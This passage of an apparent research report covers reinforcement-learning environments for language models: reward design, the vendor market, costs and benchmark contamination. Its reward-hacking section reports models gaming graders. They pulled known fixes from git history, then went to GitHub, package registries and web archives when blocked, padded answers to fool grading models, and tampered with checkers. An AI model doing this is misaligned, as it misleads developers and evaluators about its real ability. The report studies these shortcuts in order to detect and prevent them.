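This arithmetic explains why several of Epoch AI's interviewees wanted a minimum success rate of 2 or 3 per cent. The right minimum depends on the number of rollouts in each group. With 16 rollouts, the number used in CoreCraft and MiMo-V2.6, nearly three groups in four are wasted at a 2 per cent success rate. The success rate would have to be about 8 per cent for the share of wasted groups to be as low as it is with 64 rollouts at 2 per cent.

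The other rule of thumb, dropping a task when the model's success rate reaches about 70 per cent, doesn't follow from this formula, because at 70 per cent almost every group is still mixed. It doesn't follow from Zhang's measure of the training signal's strength either. That measure, p(1 − p), is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, and it is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.21 at 70 per cent and only 0.02 at 2 per cent. The likelier reason is that the model has at most 30 percentage points left to gain on that task, and the same rollouts could go to a task where it has more to learn.

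Both rules depend on the model as well as the task. One interviewee suggested a mixture in which the model passes some tasks 30 per cent of the time, some 5 per cent and some never. Another wanted tasks that share skills, so that progress on one helps with the next. As the model improves, the easier tasks stop being useful for training, and the developer has to buy or make harder ones. An environment that greatly improved one model may therefore do little for its successor.

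Hard tasks are not necessarily useful for training. Zhang cites SWE-smith, a project that creates coding tasks by inserting bugs into working programs. Its difficulty ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task but not how much the task helped in training.

### All-or-nothing and partial credit

Long tasks make the shortage of mixed groups worse, because one mistake can fail the whole attempt. Surge AI had this problem when it trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on office tasks that generally take at least 25 to 40 rounds of tool use. With all-or-nothing scoring, only 16.8 per cent of the tasks produced any reward in four attempts. The figure for a smaller Qwen model was 2.4 per cent. When Surge instead scored each attempt by the share of criteria it met, the proportion of tasks producing some reward for the larger model rose to 82.7 per cent.

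Partial credit lets the model learn even when every attempt falls short. Suppose the PC order has a rubric of five lines, and four attempts meet 4, 3, 3 and 2 of them. Under all-or-nothing scoring they all get zero, and the model learns nothing. With partial credit the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training favours the attempt that met the most lines.

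Surge's 82.7 per cent somewhat overstates the share of usable tasks because it counts every task that gave any reward, while GRPO-style training needs rewards that differ between attempts at the same task. If four attempts each meet three of five criteria, they all score 0.6, so their advantages are all zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate the importance of a trivial rubric line when it is the only difference between attempts. Suppose all four attempts miss the incompatible case and meet just one line, except that one of them also includes a greeting that the rubric asks for. The rewards are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the attempt with the greeting gets an advantage of 1.73, which is more than the nearly complete attempt got in the first example. Lowering the greeting's weight wouldn't reduce this advantage, because the division cancels the weight out. A developer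 would have to remove the line, or give no credit for it until an attempt meets the important lines.

### Reward hacking

Training favours whatever the grader scores highly, so a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

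*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in RL training at the AI company Poolside. Over one weekend, its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs, jumped 20 per cent to about 64 per cent. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks had not jumped. The model had been finding the programmers' fixes in the repositories' history.

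Most software projects track changes with Git, which keeps a snapshot of the code, called a commit, each time a programmer saves a change. Builders usually copy a whole repository and set it back to the commit before the fix. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that this only moves a pointer. The later commits stay in storage, so a model with a command line can read them, including the one with the answer.

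Poolside deleted the later history. The model then tried to copy the project from GitHub, which hosts many such projects. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the model turned to package registries and web archives. Telling it not to look up solutions reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

Leaks also occur outside the history. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model recovered the missing code from a copy that the build process had left in another folder. Models used as graders have different weaknesses. In RL experiments with the verifier for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, the model being trained learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex strings of code, which led the grading model to accept wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this. The Qwen Team saw models write increasingly long web-page code when the grader judged only the code and screenshots, but not when the grader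 operated the finished page.

The same leaks inflate test scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain examined 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. An auditing model judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved the known fix. Sealing the history and restricting web access lowered the score from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so Opus 4.8 could evidently fix many of those bugs without looking them up. The share of successful attempts that used a retrieved fix is therefore a poor guide to how much the score is inflated.

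Barber and Denain wrote that models had become better at not hacking over the previous year. Jain's figures suggest the opposite for Claude, since the same restrictions lowered the earlier Opus 4.6's score by less than a point. Gui's results complicate both accounts. Gui gave nine models hard coding tasks without internet access, in repositories that contained no trace of the answer. Nearly all of them searched for the answer anyway, but Opus 4.8 did not. The results may differ because of the set-up, as Jain found that hacking attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

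Gui argues that models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. That is plausible because training would reward such a search whenever it worked. But Gui observed the finished models rather than their training, so the experiment can't rule out other origins for the behavior.

### Closing the loopholes

The first defence against leaked solutions is to clean the starting state. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes removing later commits, links to other copies of the project, and stored objects that no branch refers to. Older version tags stay because some projects won't build without them. Xiaomi also removes build logs, compiled files and caches that might contain the solution, and blocks network access.

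The grader also needs protection, since a model that can edit the tests can make them pass. *One to More, More to One* applies the model's changes to a fresh copy of the repository and runs tests that were not in the original copy. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, the grader rebuilds each program from its source code and runs it under a user account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. If the tests don't run, the reward is zero. In one task, the model writes software that lays out web pages. Most elements on a page have the same display setting, but the grader gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are right, so a program that always outputs the common setting earns nothing.

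Builders also search their own environments for ways to get the reward without doing the work. Xiaomi used a "hack agent" for this, which started from tricks that Xiaomi's models had already used and found many that nobody had seen in training. Xiaomi closed these loopholes and reran the agent until it could find no more. A model that improves during training may still find some that the agent missed.

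So developers also monitor the rollouts for hacks. Xiaomi sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero before it calculates the group's average. If other attempts in the group passed without hacking, the hack gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. The Qwen Team used a similar monitor to penalise suspicious actions, such as searching for the original fix, and updated its list of suspicious patterns during training.

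| Average over three coding benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained with the monitor solved far more tasks properly, but its total score was almost 8 points lower, so someone who compared only the totals shown on a leaderboard would have picked the wrong model. The 0.6 per cent covers only shortcuts that the monitor recognises, which are the ones the model had been trained to avoid.

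### Testing, and making examples to imitate

To use an environment as a test, a developer keeps the model's weights fixed, runs each task and reports the share passed. The scoring rule often differs from the one used in training. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit when training the open-weight model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks, but counted each of the 150 held-out tasks as passed only if the model met every criterion. By that measure, GLM 4.6's pass rate rose from 25 to 37 per cent with training.

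Vendors can also keep adding tasks to an environment after publishing scores on it. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro passed 24.8 per cent of CoreCraft's 150 held-out tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro passed 14.4 per cent of the set Surge used later. Differences between the two model versions may explain part of that gap, but a CoreCraft score is hard to interpret without knowing which set of tasks it refers to.

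An environment can also produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. A strong model attempts each task several times, and the developer keeps the attempts that the grader passes. Zhang describes keeping only a few per task, so that easy tasks don't dominate the data. The strong model's ability limits the data, because a task it can't solve yields no examples. Its written reasoning is also useful in training. In R2E-Gym, a coding project that Zhang cites, a model trained on examples with reasoning solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 30.4 per cent without it. But customers can't see the reasoning of many commercial models, so the strongest available model isn't always the best source of examples.

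Developers often use imitation to prepare a model for RL. Surge found that its Qwen model initially failed too many tasks for RL to work, so it trained the model on examples first. A developer can thus use a single purchased environment for both imitation and RL, which makes it harder to tell afterwards how much each contributed to a gain.

Faults in the grader carry over into the examples. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 attempts from a dataset that had been used to fine-tune a coding model. In 19.4 per cent of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation that the bug report described. Many of these may be unintentional mistakes that weak tests failed to catch. Deliberate shortcuts are more worrying because a model can learn to take them itself. Wang (2026) built a small environment in which a model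 could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checked the answer. Even a small fraction of tampering examples in the fine-tuning data could teach a model to cheat.

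## Who supplies it and what laboratories pay

Developers buy many of these tasks and environments, and the time of the experts who write them, from outside companies. Most of the sellers are private and their customers disclose little, so public figures for prices and revenue come mainly from interviews, leaked documents and analysts' estimates. These rough figures show spending of billions of dollars a year, which is still much less than developers spend on computing power.

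### The suppliers

| Supplier | Examples | What a developer gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert marketplace | Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing, Handshake AI | Specialists at short notice, with the vendor handling recruitment, pay and checks | The vendor's margin; rivals use the same vendor |
| Environment start-up | Mechanize, Fleet | Copies of software, or coding tasks with tests | Small firms of uneven quality |
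| In-house team | OpenAI, xAI, ByteDance | Secrecy and control | Slow to expand into new fields |
| Software company | Salesforce, Shopify, Benchling | Knowledge of how its own product behaves | Some companies block AI agents instead |
| Open collection | Prime Intellect | Free tasks | Mostly coding and web search; open to every rival |

Mercor began as a recruitment service that used AI interviews to match foreign engineers with technology companies. It switched to supplying specialists to AI developers because so many asked for them, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts. Most of them can't be working through Mercor, since Sacra's analyst profile, *Mercor*, counts little more than 100,000 contractors hired to date and about 30,000 active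 in a given week.

The other marketplaces differ mainly in where they find people. According to Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Handshake AI grew out of a job network for students and graduates, and Turing out of a business supplying software engineers. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' main selling point is that "they have the guys". They can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire.

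Scale AI used to be one of the largest of these vendors. After Meta invested in it in 2025, several laboratories mostly stopped using it because they did not want Meta to see what data they were requesting. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the companies that took its place, including more than 35 that sell environments. Almost all of those 35 or more are at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

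Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. Anthropic probably wants many vendors to compete so that prices fall. They think OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. OpenAI is also building an in-house team to avoid paying vendors' margins. A founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories in general had moved substantially more work in-house. In *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, seanzcai writes that some buyers keep their own environments and ask vendors only for tasks, graders and reasoning traces that fit them.

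Software companies know the edge cases of their own products better than any outsider who builds a copy. Anthropic has a partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help build tasks or environments, though the terms are private. Google has an advantage because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and doesn't need to copy them.

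The largest open collection, described in Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, is free and combines 23 sets of tasks from other research groups. It has about 365,000 tasks, with roughly 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 in operating a computer by typed commands. Prime Intellect checked the tests in several of the coding sets against the original fixes. In one set 4,522 of 4,578 tasks passed, in another 2,232 of 4,703 passed, and in a third 6,275 of 32,079 remained after this check and other filters. The collection's total overstates how many tasks are usable, because it still counts all 32,079 tasks in the third set, as well as about 3,900 from public benchmarks. The collection has little for developers who want tasks such as writing legal memos or valuing companies.

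### Mercor's expansion in 2026

In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York start-up that had recreated hundreds of office applications for training AI models. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Deeptune already supplied leading laboratories and Mercor itself. The companies did not disclose the price. Mercor can now sell experts' work, tasks and software as one product, and it also publishes benchmarks.

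In November Mercor announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Some of the money went to employees selling their shares rather than to the business. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win customers there, including Chinese model developers.

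### Chinese buyers and suppliers

Chinese developers buy from American vendors. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, cites a figure of more than $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese laboratories. He argues that the US government should restrict these sales, which almost no law now covers. The figure is weakly sourced. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the data business, who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

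Two company figures in the same newsletter allow a rough check. Chinese laboratories supplied about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor's revenue for the whole first half was $614 million, so its Chinese sales that quarter were at most about $12 million, or $49 million at an annual rate. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Unless AfterQuery's sales are far above that minimum, other vendors would have to supply about $400 million. Surge may account for much of that, since Kourabi and Patel think it sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Palazzolo reports in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that Appen, an older Australian company, also increasingly serves Chinese developers. Neither Surge nor Appen has published a figure for these sales.

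The founders of Scale AI and Micro1 criticised their competitor Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

China's vendors started later. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in the spring of 2026 and, in Dagher's account, found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. In *The data industry is still immature*, tomwong001 instead writes that the industry exists, but that Chinese laboratories find its work poor and prefer to build in-house. Their researchers spend much of their time making environments by hand, and ByteDance and Alibaba have annotation teams to help them.

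*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that by November ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had all increased their purchases of outside data during the year, and DeepSeek had created a data-buying job. Moonshot still bought little from outside. UniPat, a vendor less than a year old, was reportedly discussing a funding round of about $300 million, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. Buyers had also become more demanding. Some now train models with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helps, and blacklist vendors whose data is poor.

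### What experts earn and what buyers pay

Surge's platform for contractors paid around $30 an hour in 2025, according to *Feeding the machine*. One advertisement for writing work at Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. Sacra puts the average at Mercor above $85, and *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* gives a top rate of $200. OpenAI's Project Stagecraft reportedly pays up to $500 an hour for some professions.

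The work is irregular. A 凤凰网 article describes a writer who joined several hundred people preparing questions, model answers and grading criteria. Each item took several hours. Managers called the buyer only "the client". The project paused two days after the writer started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

A vendor's price has to cover all the hours that go into a task, including review. Suppose a task like the Halden valuation takes eight hours of expert time: four to write, two to review and two for someone else to solve it blind. At $85 an hour, the experts would earn $680. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that ratio, the developer would pay about $1,020.

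That falls in the middle of the $200 to $2,000 per task that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave. A few especially complex software engineering tasks cost as much as $20,000. 虎嗅网 reports that sellers in China ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's actions in an application, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete recording of a piece of office work. These prices aren't directly comparable, because the recordings are closer to examples for a model to imitate than to tasks with graders.

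A copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them; at that price, 300 copies would cost only $6 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. tomwong001 repeats a claim that Anthropic and OpenAI pay more than $1 million for a single environment. These figures could all be right if the largest includes tasks as well as the copy. A $300,000 copy of Slack with 700 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1 million.

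Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a non-exclusive sale. That premium makes sense if a vendor could otherwise sell the same work to four or five laboratories. When several laboratories buy the same tasks, their models may improve on similar benchmarks at about the same time, and an observer could mistake that for a general advance in the field.

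### The cost of a 2,000-task set

Suppose a developer wants 2,000 office tasks, with 200 tasks to each environment. It needs ten environments.

| | Cheap | Middling | Expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tasks | $0.4m (at $200) | $2m (at $1,000) | $4m (at $2,000) |
| Ten environments | $0.2m (ten websites) | $0.76m (eight websites, two complex products) | $3m (ten complex products) |
| Total | $0.6m | $2.76m | $7m |
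| Total at 4 to 5 times the price, for exclusivity | $2.4m–$3m | $11m–$13.8m | $28m–$35m |

The exclusive totals are probably too high. Barber and Denain's interviewees did not say whether their usual prices were for exclusive work, and Kourabi and Patel say most environment start-ups sell under exclusive contracts. The usual prices may therefore already include some of the premium for exclusivity. The contracts Barber and Denain heard about are mostly worth six or seven figures a quarter, which fits the non-exclusive totals better.

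A second set would cost less, because the developer already has the environments and would pay only for new tasks. The developer could also reuse the first set on its next model, although some of those tasks would be too easy to improve a stronger model.

### Compute per task

Mechanize, which sells software engineering tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL training. For 2,000 tasks that is $4.8 million, more than the purchase price of the middling set. A developer that doesn't notice a bad task early therefore wastes more on compute than it paid for the task.

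On these numbers it can pay to buy the dearer task. Suppose that 30 per cent of tasks are faulty at $500 each, and 10 per cent at $1,000. With compute included, each sound task costs

(500 + 2,400)/0.7 = $4,143 from the cheap vendor

(1,000 + 2,400)/0.9 = $3,778 from the expensive one

so the developer saves money by paying double. Mechanize has an obvious interest in this argument, and $2,400 won't hold for every model. In Xiaomi's training run, 16 rollouts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens came to about 2 million tokens each time the model practised a task. If generating them cost $5 per million tokens, and rollouts made up 44 per cent of the RL bill as they did for Xiaomi's larger model, one round would cost about $24. The developer would have to return to the same task about a hundred times to spend $2,400. A larger model or much longer tasks would get there sooner. For a modest model that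 practises each task a few times, the task costs more than the compute, and the case for paying double largely disappears: with compute at $100 per task, the cheap vendor's sound tasks cost $857 and the expensive one's $1,222.

### From vendors' revenue to total spending

The best public financial figures are Mercor's. According to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91 per cent of that came from companies that make foundation models. Those companies therefore paid Mercor about $559 million.

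The $614 million is gross revenue, so it measures what customers spend. Mercor pays about two thirds of it to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays the same report. That left Mercor roughly $200 million before its other costs. Because the $614 million already includes contractors' pay, adding that pay when totaling the cost of expert data would count it twice.

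A run rate is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so in a fast-growing company it is far above what customers have paid. TechCrunch reports in *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* that Mercor's figures are calculated this way. Sacra puts Mercor's run rate at $760 million at the end of 2025. The Information reports that Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, which puts 2025 revenue at about $361 million, less than half the run rate.

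Mercor's run rate was $2 billion in June 2026, and Sacra estimates $3 billion for the end of October. Mercor had forecast $2.8 billion for the end of the year. If monthly revenue rose steadily after June to somewhere between those two levels, Mercor would take in $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion in the second half and $1.8 billion to $2 billion in the year. If model developers still accounted for 91 per cent of revenue, they would pay Mercor $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion for the year.

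Sources are less consistent about the other vendors' revenue. Surge had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to a Forbes report that 虎嗅网 cites, but Kourabi and Patel put its run rate closer to $1 billion at the start of 2026. For Scale in 2024, *Feeding the machine* gives a reported $870 million and Kourabi and Patel give more than $1.4 billion. The sources may be counting different things. If 35 environment start-ups each had two customers, and each customer paid $1 million a quarter, the start-ups would take in $280 million a year in total.

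| Vendor | Model developers' spending in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $1.7bn–$1.8bn | First-half accounts and later run rates |
| Surge AI | $1bn–$2bn | Earlier revenue, with room for growth |
| All others | $0.5bn–$1.5bn | About $0.3bn for environment start-ups; the rest is a guess |
| Total | about $3bn–$5bn | |

The total is too high because some of this money buys benchmarks, safety tests and rankings of chatbot answers rather than material for teaching new skills. Some of it may also be counted twice, since Mercor was paying Deeptune for environments before it bought the company.

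The largest omission is in-house work, which instead makes the estimate too low. This work is part of a laboratory's payroll and doesn't appear in vendors' accounts. It can be a large part of that payroll, since 虎嗅网's sources say that nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data. If OpenAI moved a project from Mercor to its own staff, the estimate would fall even though the model received the same training. Vendors' revenue may also become a less accurate measure of laboratories' spending as vendors find other customers. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

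### How the spending compares with compute

In January 2026, Barber and Denain compared spending on RL environments with spending on computing power. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. The first figure is about 5 per cent of the second, but they are for different companies, and the first excludes expert-written items that need no environment.

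The estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion covers expert-written data and reinforcement learning environments bought by many developers, so comparing it with OpenAI's $19 billion of research compute alone would exaggerate their cost relative to compute. If the other developers who buy from these vendors together spend one to two times as much on research compute as OpenAI, the total is $38 billion to $57 billion. The purchased material would then cost 5 to 13 per cent as much as compute. This range is rough because the compute total is an assumption.

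It is hard to tell whether the share is rising. On the estimate above, Mercor's revenue will have grown about fivefold from 2025 to 2026, while OpenAI's research compute was due to double. But part of Mercor's growth came from work that Scale lost. Spending across all vendors was perhaps $2 billion in 2025, about half of it with Surge. To outpace a doubling of compute, it would have to exceed $4 billion in 2026, the middle of the estimated range. The share may well have risen, but most of the evidence comes from one company's accounts.

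### Why a small cost can have a large effect

A developer can't run RL without tasks, however much compute it buys, and poor tasks mean paying for rollouts that teach the model nothing. Barber and Denain make the same point about adding compute without good environments. The share of the budget spent on tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much worse the model would be without them.

There is a reasonable objection. If laboratories could buy as much good data as they liked, they would keep buying until an extra dollar of data did no more for the model than an extra dollar of compute. A small share of the budget would then mean that more data had little to add. In a simple formula that economists use,

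Q = C^0.95 × D^0.05

where Q is the quality of the model, C is compute and D is data, a developer who spends its money as well as possible puts 5 per cent of it into data. Doubling the data then raises Q by only 3.5 per cent, while doubling the compute raises it by 93 per cent. But with no data at all, Q is zero. Even in this formula, the 5 per cent describes the effect of buying a little more and not what the existing data contributes.

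Laboratories can't buy all the good data they want because vendors struggle to maintain quality as they produce more. One founder told Barber and Denain that this was the only thing limiting the company's revenue. When supply is limited, an extra sound task can be worth much more than its price. Annual spending also understates how much material a developer has, since it can keep using websites it bought in earlier years.

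## How closely purchased data follows the benchmarks

Two developers could each pay $1 million for 1,000 tasks and see very different benchmark gains because only one set resembles the benchmark. Knowing how closely the purchased tasks match the benchmark therefore helps readers interpret a score.

### A scale of closeness

Suppose that the Halden valuation task became part of a public benchmark. Training material could then stand at any of five distances from it.

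| Closeness | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own items | The Halden task, or a copy with the names and figures changed | Contamination |
| Same authors, same template | The same bankers write a refinancing task, following the same instructions for files, prompt and rubric | Targeting |
| Same format | Another vendor's bankers write valuation tasks that run in the benchmark's harness | Targeting |
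| Same skill, another format | Textbook exercises on valuation | Ordinary teaching |
| Unrelated practice | Fixing bugs in a web server | Ordinary teaching |

Four questions are enough to place an item. Ask them in order and stop at the first yes:

1. Would learning to solve this item be enough to solve a particular benchmark item? (Own items.)
2. Did the benchmark's authors write it, or did someone else follow their instructions? (Same template.)
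3. Could the benchmark's harness run it, and its grader score it, with little or no conversion? (Same format.)
4. Does it practise a skill that the benchmark needs? (Same skill.)

An item with four noes is unrelated practice.

The wording of question 1 is adapted from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), which calls such an item a semantic duplicate if its wording differs from the benchmark item's. One of the paper's examples is an exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, that asks for a function to flatten a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a differently written function that does the same job. The exercise is common, so the function may not have been copied, but it still belongs with the benchmark's own items because it supplies the answer.

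Question 3 distinguishes targeting a benchmark from teaching its subject, and it is the most debatable of the four. A model that practises in the benchmark's format learns the subject, but also which tool to try first, how long an answer should be and what the grader tends to reward. Those habits may be of little use elsewhere. For some tests, such as physics questions with one-line answers, the format reveals little, so only the content of the data can show whether someone was targeting the benchmark. A dataset finished before the benchmark existed can't have been modelled on it, though it may raise the score just as much.

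A large dataset usually contains items at several distances from a benchmark, so the most useful description gives the share at each distance. Even a small share of near-copies can matter. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 items in the Olmo data are semantic duplicates, and in their experiments that rate raised scores on one benchmark. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) estimates that one exact copy of a mathematics benchmark in the pretraining data lowers a model's prediction error on that benchmark below what any amount of compute could achieve with clean data.

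Researchers don't all use the same categories. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "task contamination" for the presence of a benchmark's published training examples in pretraining data, and treats leaked test items as a more severe case. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A model that has seen three such questions may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can treat the next as a familiar pattern. In this report, that would count as targeting if someone wrote the 10,000 questions to resemble the test. The example shows why targeting can change what a test measures even when every test question is new.

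### What a search for copies can find

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports an unusually careful check for overlap. The check compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, about 5 million pairs, to find shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This kind of search addresses question 1 but can't rule out targeting.

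Most checks are cruder. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several developers' published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent. Together, the filters removed 10.9 per cent of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and 0.6 per cent for MBPP. At least 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems and every MBPP problem had a duplicate in the data. The CodeForces figure is more worrying, because MBPP's exercises are so elementary that some overlap is unavoidable. Exact copies also got through. One of Olmo's RL datasets contained at least half of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, until the Olmo team corrected it.

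Benchmark developers can make copying easier to detect. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) recommends planting canary strings in the benchmark's files. These are random sequences of characters that a model could reproduce only if it had trained on the files. The paper also recommends keeping whole families of tasks out of training and regenerating tasks with new values. Canary strings can't detect new tasks that a vendor writes in the benchmark's style.

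### What the catalogues offer

Vendors increasingly sell ready-made datasets as well as custom work, and they describe many of these datasets by naming related benchmarks. Turing's *Get Curated Research Datasets* offers data for coding benchmarks "including SWE-Bench and SWE-Bench-Verified". Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen and can't game* lists "related benchmarks" beside each dataset.

Some products come very close to a test's own items. Toloka sells 1,300 coding tasks for evaluation or training, and uses the same tasks to compare models in its Toloka Arena. Toloka responds to worries about contamination by saying that it has never published the data. That protects the Arena from web crawlers, but not from a customer who buys the tasks and trains on them, unless Toloka keeps some tasks back or leaves that customer's models out. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* states the general rule that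 the same task can't be both released training data and an uncontaminated test item. SuperAnnotate's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Datasets* includes document questions from the company's work with Databricks on the benchmark OfficeQA, and a buyer would want to know how many of them are in the benchmark. Prime Intellect's free collection offers SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks through the same interface as its training sets, which is useful for testing but means a developer could train on them by mistake.

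Mercor's APEX-Agents tasks are the clearest case of training data that shares its authors and template with a benchmark. In *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), Mercor trains two open-weight models on 1,928 tasks, four for every task in the benchmark, in the benchmark's three fields of consulting, banking and law. Mercor writes that the training tasks have the "same shape" as the public benchmark but share no project folders or prompts with it, "so there is no contamination". That is right if contamination means reusing the benchmark's items, but the tasks still target the benchmark about as closely as training data can. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* lists a larger APEX-Agents set of 2,620 tasks, about a quarter of them in other fields such as medicine and human resources.

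The same catalogue has 12,000 tasks in an extension of SWE-bench, 10,000 named after Terminal-Bench (a benchmark of command-line work) and 3,558 named after BrowseComp (a benchmark of web research). Mercor also sells sets named after GDPval and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The SWE-bench extension is 24 times the size of SWE-bench Verified, and Mercor calls it "contamination-resistant". That term describes its value as a test, but a buyer who trains on it is still practising the kind of task in SWE-bench.

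Other products match a benchmark's format but were not made by its creators. Toloka built 200 science tasks to the "format and taxonomy" of Terminal-Bench Science, and its scientific coding tasks come in files that the SciCode benchmark's harness can read. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises repository tasks that are compatible with SWE-bench "out of the box". It also lists sets called "Toolathlon" and "GDPval-Verified". Toolathlon is a public benchmark of long tasks that use many software tools, and Surge's set covers office documents, company systems and live services. GDPval-Verified has tasks from 30 professional fields, each with an expert's reference answer. These descriptions suggest that both sets either use the format of the benchmark they are named after or extend it slightly. A shared name is weaker evidence than a shared file format, so a buyer would have to run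 a few tasks in the benchmark's harness to be sure.

It is less clear how closely Scale AI's environments follow benchmarks. Scale AI reports that open-source models trained in them improved on "the corresponding public benchmarks", which implies that each environment matches a test, but the match could be in format or only in skill. Surge AI's chart-reading and science sets look more like ordinary teaching, because they cover broad skills and Surge doesn't tie them to a particular test. A model seems to improve more on tests that are closer to its training data. When Surge trained a model on its Toolathlon set, the model's scores rose most on held-out tasks from the set, less on Toolathlon itself, and least on two other tool-use benchmarks.

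### When one company writes the test and the practice

Mercor, Surge, Scale and Toloka all sell material for both training and evaluation. There are innocent reasons to sell both, since a company that has recruited hundreds of bankers to write a benchmark can also ask them for training tasks, and people who can write good tests can usually do this well.

A vendor that both sells training data and publishes benchmarks has a reason to publish benchmarks that current models fail and that its own data can help them pass. At a 2026 machine-learning conference, Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI* cited poor results on Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks that Scale helped create, and then presented Scale's training environments as a way to close the gaps. The results may be accurate, but both low scores on a vendor's benchmark and higher scores after training help advertise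 the vendor's data.

The vendor's writers also know things about their own benchmark that outsiders can't easily learn: what the graders look for, which kinds of trap the tasks tend to contain, and how much detail a passing answer needs. A laboratory that buys practice tasks from them can overtake one that doesn't, without its model being any better at banking. A leaderboard won't show this unless the vendor marks which models trained on its data. Mercor has released the training script and trained models from its own runs, along with all 480 benchmark tasks, but it hasn't published a list of which commercial models trained on the tasks it sells.

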